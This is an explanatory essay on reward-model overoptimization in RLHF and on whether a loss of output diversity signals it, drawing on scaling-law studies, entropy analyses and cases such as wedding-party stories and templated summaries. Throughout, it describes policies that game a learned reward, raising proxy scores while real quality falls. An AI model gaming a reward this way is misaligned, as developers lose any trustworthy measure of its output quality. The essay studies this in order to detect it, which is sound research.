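# Loss of output diversity as a sign of reward-model overoptimization

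## Reward models, overoptimization and measures of diversity

Developers commonly train a language model to produce outputs that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, the scores can keep rising after the outputs have begun to get worse. This failure is called reward-model overoptimization, and when it occurs, the outputs often become more alike too. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training from human feedback, lists typical signs of overoptimization in early chat models, including stock phrases, hedging and the word "JavaScript" repeated over and over. Falling quality is hard to measure because somebody has to judge the outputs, while a computer can easily count repeated phrases. It would therefore be useful to know whether a loss of variety indicates a loss of quality.

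### Training against a reward model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. This gives a distribution over whole outputs for each prompt, and researchers call the model in training, viewed as this distribution, the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on demonstrations of good answers. They keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference model and later measure how far the policy drifts from it.

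Next they collect preference data, in which each item has a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check. The annotator preferred the longer answer. The label does not show whether the reason was accuracy, length or the polite caution, so a reward model trained on many such labels has to infer which qualities annotators prefer.

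The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The training loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Adding ten points to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, because both depend only on score differences, so anyone comparing scores from two reward models has to recenter them first.

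Then the policy itself changes. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected. The standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limits how far a single update can go. Developers usually also subtract a penalty for total drift, so that training maximizes

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

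The KL divergence is the average, over outputs sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. If the reference model gives two answers 50% each and the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The optimal policy for this objective has an exact formula, which already implies some narrowing.

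### Proxy reward, gold reward and Goodhart's law

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. It may come from a reward model or from a rule, such as a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem. The gold reward is the quality that the proxy is meant to measure. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they estimate it with human raters, a stronger model or a held-out test. Exploitation, also known as reward hacking, means gaining proxy reward through outputs that do not earn gold reward.

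*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a gap for each output as the true reward minus the proxy reward. The proxy–gold gap is more convenient for following a whole run. It is the change in proxy reward since training began minus the change in gold reward, on comparable scales. This gap can become wide while the gold reward is still rising. Overoptimization is the stronger condition in which the proxy reward still rises but the gold reward falls.

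The general idea is older than machine learning. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version, which Lambert credits to a 1996 essay by Hoskin, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized policy gets high proxy scores on new prompts too, so testing it on new prompts with the same reward model will not reveal the problem. Anthropic's researchers tried a partial remedy in 2022. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized against only one. They used the other as a check, though presumably a weak one for errors that both halves share.

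### The gold-judge experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the truth because human labels cost too much to collect at every stage of many runs. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

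They applied the pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model alone, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in gold reward, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

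reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gain and β governs how fast it declines; both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then found that it still fitted up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning form cannot be right very near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

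Larger proxy reward models had smaller β, so gold reward held up longer when policies were optimized against them. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same result, so KL divergence cannot serve as a common measure across methods. With a KL penalty, gold reward followed the same curve and only leveled off sooner, much as it would with early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

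Independent noise in the proxy reward would make gold reward rise more slowly, but it would not make it fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variances, selecting for high proxy scores would select partly for luck, and each point of proxy reward would bring half a point of gold. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy moving into kinds of output that the reward model never saw in training, where its scores stop tracking quality. For example, a reward model may have learned "longer is better" from answers of ordinary length. This explanation also gives some reason to expect sameness, since training will push a feature into every answer if it is over-rewarded on every prompt. But the fitted curves have no term for diversity, and a policy could in principle drift into many different kinds of bad output.

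### What later work confirmed and revised

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall with open models, including when they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. A KL penalty of 0.2 removed the decline but substantially reduced performance. Combining five reward models, either by taking the lowest score or by lowering the reward when the models disagreed, removed it with a KL penalty of only 0.01 and almost no loss of performance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

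For the horizontal axis, Gao and colleagues computed the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000, but the true value cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact when every output is improbable, as with long texts, but it overestimates the divergence when the model keeps producing the same few outputs.

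Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one in which the achievable gold gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Under this law, the sensible KL budget grows with log M, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles it. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and got close fits, though for their smallest proxy a plain log M fit about as well. They reweighted or selected samples from a fixed model and have not yet tested the law on policies in training.

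It is less settled how well a KL penalty prevents overoptimization. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not very rare, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward with no improvement in quality, despite the penalty. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed. Constraining the policy less sometimes helps. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of judge models and rated them with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. In one run, the gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. In another set of runs, however, weakening the pull toward the reference model fiftyfold raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Distance from the reference model is evidently a poor sign of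 lost quality by itself.

### Measures of diversity

KL divergence does not measure diversity. Suppose the reference model gives four answers probabilities of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, and the policy gives them 5%, 5%, 45% and 45%. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 1.76 nats, but its output is exactly as diverse as the reference model's.

**Token entropy**, −Σ p log p, measures in nats how spread out the probabilities for the next token are. Probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% give 1.04 nats, while 98%, 1% and 1% give 0.11. Researchers average it over the positions in a text. It requires little extra computation during training because the policy already computes those probabilities. However, it combines uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to word it.

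**Distinct n-grams** are counted in the finished text. An n-gram is a run of n words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. "The cat sat on the mat" has six words, five of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.83. Its five word pairs all differ, so distinct-2 is 1. *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (2018) credits the measure to Li, Galley and colleagues, who wanted to stop chatbots from repeatedly answering "I don't know", in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015). Long texts reuse words and so score lower. *SPA* (2026), a paper on teaching models new knowledge, therefore cuts every text to 100 words before comparing them.

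**Repetition** measures detect wording that appears in more than one place. In *SPA*, self-repetition is the proportion of four-word sequences that recur. "As an AI model I cannot say" and "As an AI model I cannot know" contain eight such sequences in total, six of which also appear in the other sentence, so the score is 75%. Self-BLEU scores each output's overlap with all the others, and the compression ratio measures how much a file shrinks when compressed, since repetitive files shrink more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting all three because they correlate only weakly with one another.

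**Embedding similarity** measures how close outputs are in meaning. An embedding model turns each output into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is their similarity. One minus the cosine is their distance. Within-prompt diversity is the average distance between outputs for the same prompt, and across-prompt diversity is the average distance between outputs for different prompts. For example, suppose a policy produces two outputs for each of two prompts, and each output's vector points either east or north. If both vectors for one prompt point east and both for the other point north, the within-prompt distance is 0 and the across-prompt distance is 1. If each prompt has one vector pointing in each direction, the within-prompt distance is 1 and the across-prompt distance is 0.5. The Vendi Score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs,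 so two outputs with a cosine of 0.8 count as about 1.4.

A large fall in within-prompt or across-prompt diversity during training is a diversity collapse, and a word, theme, style or answer on which the outputs keep converging is an attractor. Whether a collapse has happened can depend on the measure. Here are two invented sets of answers to a request for advice on sleeping better:

| | One tip, reworded | Three tips, one template |
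|---|---|---|
| Outputs | avoid coffee after noon / skip caffeine past midday / no espresso following lunch | you need less coffee / you need more exercise / you need darker curtains |
| Distinct-1 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Distinct-2 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| Different pieces of advice | 1 | 3 |

The reworded tip is the more diverse set by word counts, but a good embedding model should rank it as the less diverse one. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) calls diversity of wording "form diversity" and diversity of meaning "content diversity", and *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found low agreement between measures of the two. The same split appears in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which followed the open Olmo 3 models through their training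 stages. On story prompts, the version trained to reason step by step went from 0.23 to 0.80 on a length-corrected count of distinct n-grams, while its embedding distance dropped from 0.54 to 0.20.

### When a symptom is informative

A given drop in a diversity measure, relative to the reference model, is a useful sign of overoptimization only if it is much more common in runs whose gold reward is falling than in runs whose gold reward is still rising. Suppose 20 of 100 runs are overoptimized and 18 of those show the drop. If 60 of the 80 healthy runs also show it, seeing the drop raises the probability of overoptimization only from 20% to 23%. If only 8 of them do, it raises the probability to 69%. To help decide when to stop a run, the drop must also appear no later than the peak in gold reward.

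A model can lose diversity without being overoptimized. In a study by Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 models writing stories won more than 97% of comparisons against the base model, with another language model as judge, after the embedding distance between their stories had fallen by more than half. The reasoning version had lost 62% of its diversity, averaged over all tasks, during fine-tuning on demonstrations, before any reward was used. Diversity loss from reward optimization therefore has to be measured from the reference model. In one setting that Raychev and colleagues studied, 94% of the outputs from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating began with the same line. That case is harder to classify because the gold judge is a learned model and may have overrated formulaic outputs.

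Overoptimized runs do not always become less diverse. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports experiments with an added reward for entropy. This entropy bonus shrank in the stable runs and grew in the overoptimized ones, so a monitor that treated falling entropy as a warning sign would have flagged the stable runs instead.

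## How much narrowing to expect from a correct reward

Training against a reward usually narrows a policy even when the reward is exactly right, because raising the probability of better answers lowers the probability of the others. A drop in diversity can be evidence of overoptimization only if it is larger than a correct reward would have caused. For KL-penalized training, the optimal policy has an exact formula, so one can calculate how much narrowing to expect from the objective alone.

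### The exact optimum

Let π(y) be the policy's probability for an output y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and R(y) the reward. Let β be the weight on the KL penalty. (The earlier formula for the objective used τ for this weight, and it has nothing to do with the β in Gao and colleagues' curves.) For a single prompt, training maximizes the policy's average of

R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

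Now define a target distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity in this form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

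Z cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β

A 1-point lead in R multiplies an output's odds against a rival by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.2 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. As β shrinks, the top-scoring output takes nearly all the probability, however small its lead and whether or not R is correct.

### A right and a wrong reward with the same entropy

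Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, each with a probability of 25% under the reference model. One answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. At β = 0.5, the rewarded answer has a weight of e² = 7.39 against 1 for each of the others, so its probability rises to 7.39/10.39, or 71%. Entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.92 nats, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.47 nats. These numbers are the same whichever answer earns the reward. The policy gives the right answer 71% of the time if the reward is correct, but only 10% of the time if a wrong answer earns the reward.

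| β | Rewarded answer | Each other answer | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.0015 | 1.38 |

A developer cannot use entropy to tell the two cases apart at any β. Comparing the measured entropy with the expected entropy would not help, because the developer would have to calculate the expected value from the proxy's scores, which contain the error.

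The tie is exact only because the four answers started out equally likely. If the reference model instead gives the right answer 70% probability and each wrong one 10%, entropy starts at 0.94 nats. In this example, falling entropy is a good sign at β = 0.5. A correct reward lowers it to 0.27 nats, while a reward for one of the wrong answers raises it to 1.06, because that answer's probability has to pass the right one's before it can dominate.

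### Exploitation that raises entropy

The effect is larger when a reward model overrates many outputs. Suppose the reference model gives one good answer a probability of 0.9 and a hundred nonsense strings 0.001 each, and the proxy scores every string 1 point above the good answer. At β = 0.2, each string's odds relative to the good answer grow 148-fold. The good answer's probability falls to 0.06, and the strings' combined probability rises to 0.94. The average proxy reward rises by 0.84 points. Entropy also rises, from 0.79 to 4.56 nats, so a monitor that checks only for a loss of diversity would miss the overoptimization.

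That result depends on the strings' scores being equal. If one string scores another point above the rest, the optimal policy's entropy is 2.56 nats at β = 0.2 and 0.05 at β = 0.1. Exploitation can therefore widen a policy under moderate optimization pressure and collapse it under stronger pressure, and in both cases the good answer has almost disappeared. Real reward models rarely give a hundred different texts exactly the same score, which is some reason to expect collapse eventually, but this is little help to a developer who wants an early warning.

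### Collapse by design

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue from the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026) that successful training should reduce diversity. A mode here is a region of likely outputs, such as one way of solving a problem. They count a policy as diverse only if it gives all high-reward outputs high probability, and they identify two common conditions under which the optimal policy isn't diverse in this sense.

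A small β narrows the output distribution when rewards vary between outputs. At β = 0.001, a commonly used value, scoring 0.1 points higher than another output multiplies an output's relative odds by e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. No reward model is precise enough to justify a factor that large, but it follows from the objective even if the reward is perfect.

The other condition is equal rewards with unequal starting probabilities. A checker for mathematics problems typically gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. The reward term in the ratio formula is then zero for any two correct answers, so the odds between them stay the same as under the reference model, whatever β is. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a familiar method 30% of the time and by a rare method 2% of the time, and fails otherwise. With strong training, the failures disappear and the two methods approach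 94% and 6%. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in reasoning models, objects to this tendency because rare methods that work stay rare. But "collapse" is a strong word for it, since the rare method has become three times as common and the 15 to 1 odds between the methods were already present in the reference model.

Training can leave a policy narrower than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. Any run that settled on 2 must have missed the optimum, which favors 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts,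 and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability.

Another common explanation for narrowing is the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the policy's own outputs, so a policy can ignore a mode without being penalized much. Forward KL averages over the other distribution's outputs, so it penalizes the policy for missing modes. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the two as mode-seeking and mode-covering. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this contrast comes from models too simple to fit their target. A large language model can fit a target with many modes under either divergence, so diversity depends on whether the target has many modes. Under the conditions above, it tends not to with either penalty.

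*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to show that KL penalties "prevent mode collapse", because every output that the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. This is consistent with the narrowing in the table above, where each unrewarded answer still has a probability of 0.00005 at β = 0.1, but a user would almost never see one.

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the remedy GX-Chen and colleagues propose, changes the rewards. Among the outputs that score above a threshold, it picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model as an anchor. It then gives every other output above the threshold the anchor's reward plus a bonus, which is β times the log of the anchor's reference probability divided by that output's. The bonus offsets the difference in reference probability, so all these outputs are equally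 likely in the new target distribution. For the rare method above, the bonus would be β log 15, or 0.027 points at β = 0.01. On the task of producing 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give the two answers nearly equally often.

They also trained a chat model against a learned reward model and scored it with a second one that was not used in training. Ordinary training with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt, raised the second model's score from 1.17 to 1.32, a gain not much larger than the standard error of 0.10. Diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while the number of functionally different answers changed little, from 4.01 to 3.96. The better version of MARA scored 1.60 and gave 4.62 functionally different answers, though its embedding diversity was also 0.193.

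MARA spreads probability evenly over whatever the reward model scores highly. It would keep the hundred nonsense strings equally likely even if the reward model scored one higher than the rest. A developer who uses MARA may get better outputs, but can no longer expect exploitation of the reward model to make outputs less diverse.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues make an earlier argument about opinions in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). In their example, 51% of people prefer one response to a question and 49% prefer the other. A correct reward model scores the first slightly higher, so a policy that simply maximizes reward gives that response every time. They want the policy to reproduce the 51–49 split instead.

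A KL penalty does not achieve this, because the optimal policy multiplies people's preferences by the reference model's. At β = 1, if people prefer one answer 70% to 30% and the reference model favors the same answer 80% to 20%, the policy's odds are (0.7 × 0.8) to (0.3 × 0.2), or about 90% to 10%. If the reference model puts almost all its probability on one answer, the policy will too, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. Replacing the KL divergence with other standard divergences does not remove the bias. The bias can also make the split more even than people's own. If the reference model favors the other answer 80% to 20%, the same preferences give about 37% to 63%, so the policy favors the answer fewer people prefer.

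To show that collapse happens in practice, they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect the cause is length, since a text's probability shrinks with every added token. If so, the finding is weaker evidence of narrow opinions than it looks, because a view that takes many words to express can have many phrasings that are each improbable but together make up a large share of the probability.

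Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus for responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. It cut a measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. In the Llama runs at β = 0.1, the models trained with the remedy matched preferences better than the standard model but had lower entropy (0.82 to 0.90, against 0.92).

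Xiao and colleagues argue that collapse remains even with an oracle, a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly. Earlier researchers blamed such biases on the reward model, either because it had overfitted scarce labels or because a single score cannot represent people who disagree. On that account, collapse is a kind of exploitation, and a better reward model should cure it. A given run can lose diversity for both reasons, but it follows from Xiao and colleagues' mathematics that a collapse alone cannot show that the reward model was wrong.

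Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, add a cause of narrowing unrelated to rewards, namely too little data. They measure how often two responses to the same prompt match, or how similar they are, and compare this with human responses. On three social surveys, three of four models initially repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as people did. On programming problems, the models' initial ratios to the human level ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human data moved the ratios toward 1 from both sides. More data reduces this kind of narrowness, but not the kind built into the reward objective. The results also imply that a reference model may start out too diverse, in which case some loss of diversity during reward training would be a correction.

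### Entropy spent on verified rewards

The formulas describe finished training with a perfect optimizer. The best evidence of how real runs progress under a nearly correct reward comes from tasks where a program checks the answer. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, which they chose to avoid reward hacking. They used no KL penalty by default. In every run, token entropy dropped sharply and then kept falling toward zero, while accuracy on separate test problems rose quickly and leveled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

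A two-parameter curve fitted the relationship:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

Here R is test accuracy, H is token entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the data. Exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens the policy is choosing between, so accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. Lowering entropy from 1 nat to 0.5 raises accuracy by 1.07a, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds only 0.65a. At zero entropy accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a, and Cui and colleagues conclude that policies trade entropy for reward until the entropy runs out. An alarm that treated a steep fall in entropy as a sign of overoptimization would have gone off in all of these runs while accuracy was rising fastest.

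They also derived why entropy falls. A training step changes entropy in proportion to the negative covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage, which is how much better than expected the response scored. If a policy gives two tokens 90% and 10%, reinforcing the common one lowers entropy from 0.33 nats toward zero. Reinforcing the rare one raises entropy to 0.69 nats, when the two are equally likely, and then lowers it. A capable model tends to give good answers high probability already, so a correct reward lowers entropy from the start. Reinforcing an exploit that starts out rare should instead raise entropy until the exploit becomes common. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) criticizes an assumption behind their estimate of entropy change as unreasonable, but it mainly objects to using the estimate to control training.

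Accuracy can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped, recovered and then stayed near that level. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the bonus, where entropy had collapsed. Over training, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on a test of following instructions, and it was close to zero on one set of mathematics problems. They also found that entropy fell further when the training problems were less varied. So even with reliable rewards, the size of the fall in entropy and its relation to quality both depend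 on the setup.

### Clipping that lowers entropy whatever the reward

Some of the fall in diversity comes from clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit each update, rather than from the reward. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, often 20%, since the responses were sampled, the algorithm stops reinforcing it. A matching lower limit stops the algorithm from suppressing a token too far. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit raises it.

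Language models usually give one token nearly all of the probability. In a 3-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues examined, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. The upper limit, a 20% relative increase, never restrains a token at 95%, because reaching it would take the token past 100%. A token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by holding back rare tokens, while the lower limit raises entropy by protecting them from suppression.

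To isolate the effect, Park and colleagues trained models on random rewards, which contain no information about quality. With both limits at 20%, the upper limit had the stronger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. It also fell with a KL penalty. Entropy stayed roughly constant in a randomly initialized model, whose token probabilities were nearly uniform.

Correct rewards then lowered entropy further. When the upper limit was removed and the lower one kept, entropy rose under random rewards but fell under correct ones. However, Jin and colleagues saw entropy rise under correct rewards after raising the upper limit only from 20% to 28%, so even the direction of the change can depend on the model and settings.

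Average accuracy did not follow entropy closely. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on correct rewards, its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 38.2%, compared with 38.0% with both limits. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%. Across 15 combinations of limits with a smaller model, higher entropy consistently went with more problems solved at least once but had no clear relation to average accuracy. A difference in entropy between runs with different clipping limits may therefore come from the limits rather than the reward.

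## Recurring outputs traced to a reward: wedding parties and goblins

A correct reward can narrow a policy as much as a wrong one, so the amount of narrowing is weak evidence of its cause. The content the outputs share can be better evidence. If most of a model's stories contain the same unlikely event, a developer can check whether some reward favors it. Known recurring outputs include apologies, which one reward model scored too highly, and a single glossy style in generated images. The best-known examples in text are wedding parties and goblins.

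### Wedding parties

Researchers at OpenAI once trained a language model against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment, and accidentally trained it too far. Whatever opening they gave it from a collection of fiction, the language model continued the story until it reached a wedding party. The transitions usually made sense, but at least once it dropped the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding party.

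According to Christiano, the reward model predicted only the sentiment of the continuation, and predicted it poorly. It was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding earned the highest score however the story began. A reward for doing what the user asked would favor different outputs for different prompts.

The formula for the optimal policy implies that a reward like this can override almost any prompt. Suppose the reference model ends 10% of romances but only 0.1% of crime stories with a wedding. If a wedding raises the reward by 10β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty, the odds of a wedding grow about 22,000-fold in both cases. The optimal policy then ends 99.96% of romances and 96% of crime stories with a wedding.

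The evidence for this case is a recollection. Christiano told the story to another researcher, who wrote it down as "something like this". The account includes no samples, scores or measurements, so nobody can check how many stories ended in weddings or when in training the pattern appeared.

The wedding-party case is still useful because the most common warning sign, low token entropy, might have missed it. A commenter on *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, suggested that a policy trained this way with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) could have normal token entropy. The policy could reach the wedding by many routes, with many options for each word.

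A rough calculation supports the commenter. Suppose a policy writes 200-token stories with an average entropy of 2 nats per token, or 400 nats per story. If it has 20 equally likely kinds of ending, the choice of ending accounts for log 20, or about 3, of those 400 nats. If every story then ends with a wedding but the wording stays as varied as before, average entropy falls only from 2 to 1.985 nats per token.

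The commenter proposed comparing whole outputs with embeddings instead, which should work better if the embeddings reflect that every story contains a wedding. The post's author replied that they had already tried OpenAI's embeddings on their own samples and given up because similar completions had distant embeddings. Rating the stories one at a time would not help much either, because each wedding might suit its own story, and a reward model that scores single outputs cannot penalize repetition across stories.

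### Summaries in a shared template

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence for an attractor in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, because they published samples and had people judge the quality. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, varying the KL penalty to change how strongly each policy optimized an early reward model. Paid labelers then compared the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization made the summaries better. Under stronger optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with their preferences.

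Stiennon and colleagues printed eight summaries from an overoptimized policy. All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row, the misspelling "thoght", "dumbass" and "pls". Six use the word "stubbornly", and six mention a compromise. The posts cover topics as different as a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and learning gymnastics, and the summaries still roughly convey what each is about.

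The template also seems to have introduced errors. One poster had been out of work for almost a year and, according to the human-written summary, was in debt and struggling for motivation. In the policy's summary, the poster is putting off the job search for medical reasons, which do not appear in the human-written summary. In several of the other summaries, someone also puts something off and gives a reason.

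These summaries converged on the same wording but kept different subjects, whereas the stories converged on a subject. This fits Christiano's explanation, because a reward model for summaries scores each summary against its post. A summary about a wedding would presumably score badly for a post about a fridge, but a phrase that the reward model scores too highly can go into every summary. Counting repeated phrases across prompts would easily detect this template, but measuring how much the topics differ might not.

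Stiennon and colleagues expected the KL penalty to act as an entropy bonus that discourages the policy from collapsing to a single mode, and to keep outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. A weak penalty therefore weakens both protections, and the eight samples cannot show which one mattered more. Since they are only examples, they also don't show how often the template appeared.

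### An attractor blamed on the wrong training

An attractor does not prove that a reward caused it. In 2022, people experimenting with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI instruction-following model, noticed that it kept returning to the same answers. When they asked "are bugs real?", it nearly always replied that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on the next token. When they asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while an older model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly. When they rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue, it often still ended with the same sentence.

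OpenAI had used supervised learning to train the model that showed these attractors, fine-tuning it on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The researcher who described the attractors wrongly blamed human-feedback training, and other people repeated the claim for months.

Conjecture then examined text-davinci-003, the successor OpenAI trained with PPO against a reward model. It did not collapse to 97, and across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. In another supposed attractor, a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, the narrator kept walking out early. The older davinci did the same in six of ten completions, so the ending was not specific to the fine-tuned model. The post suggests that reward training may preserve more entropy because it usually includes a KL penalty, which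 ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacks.

I would not infer much more than that from a handful of prompts.

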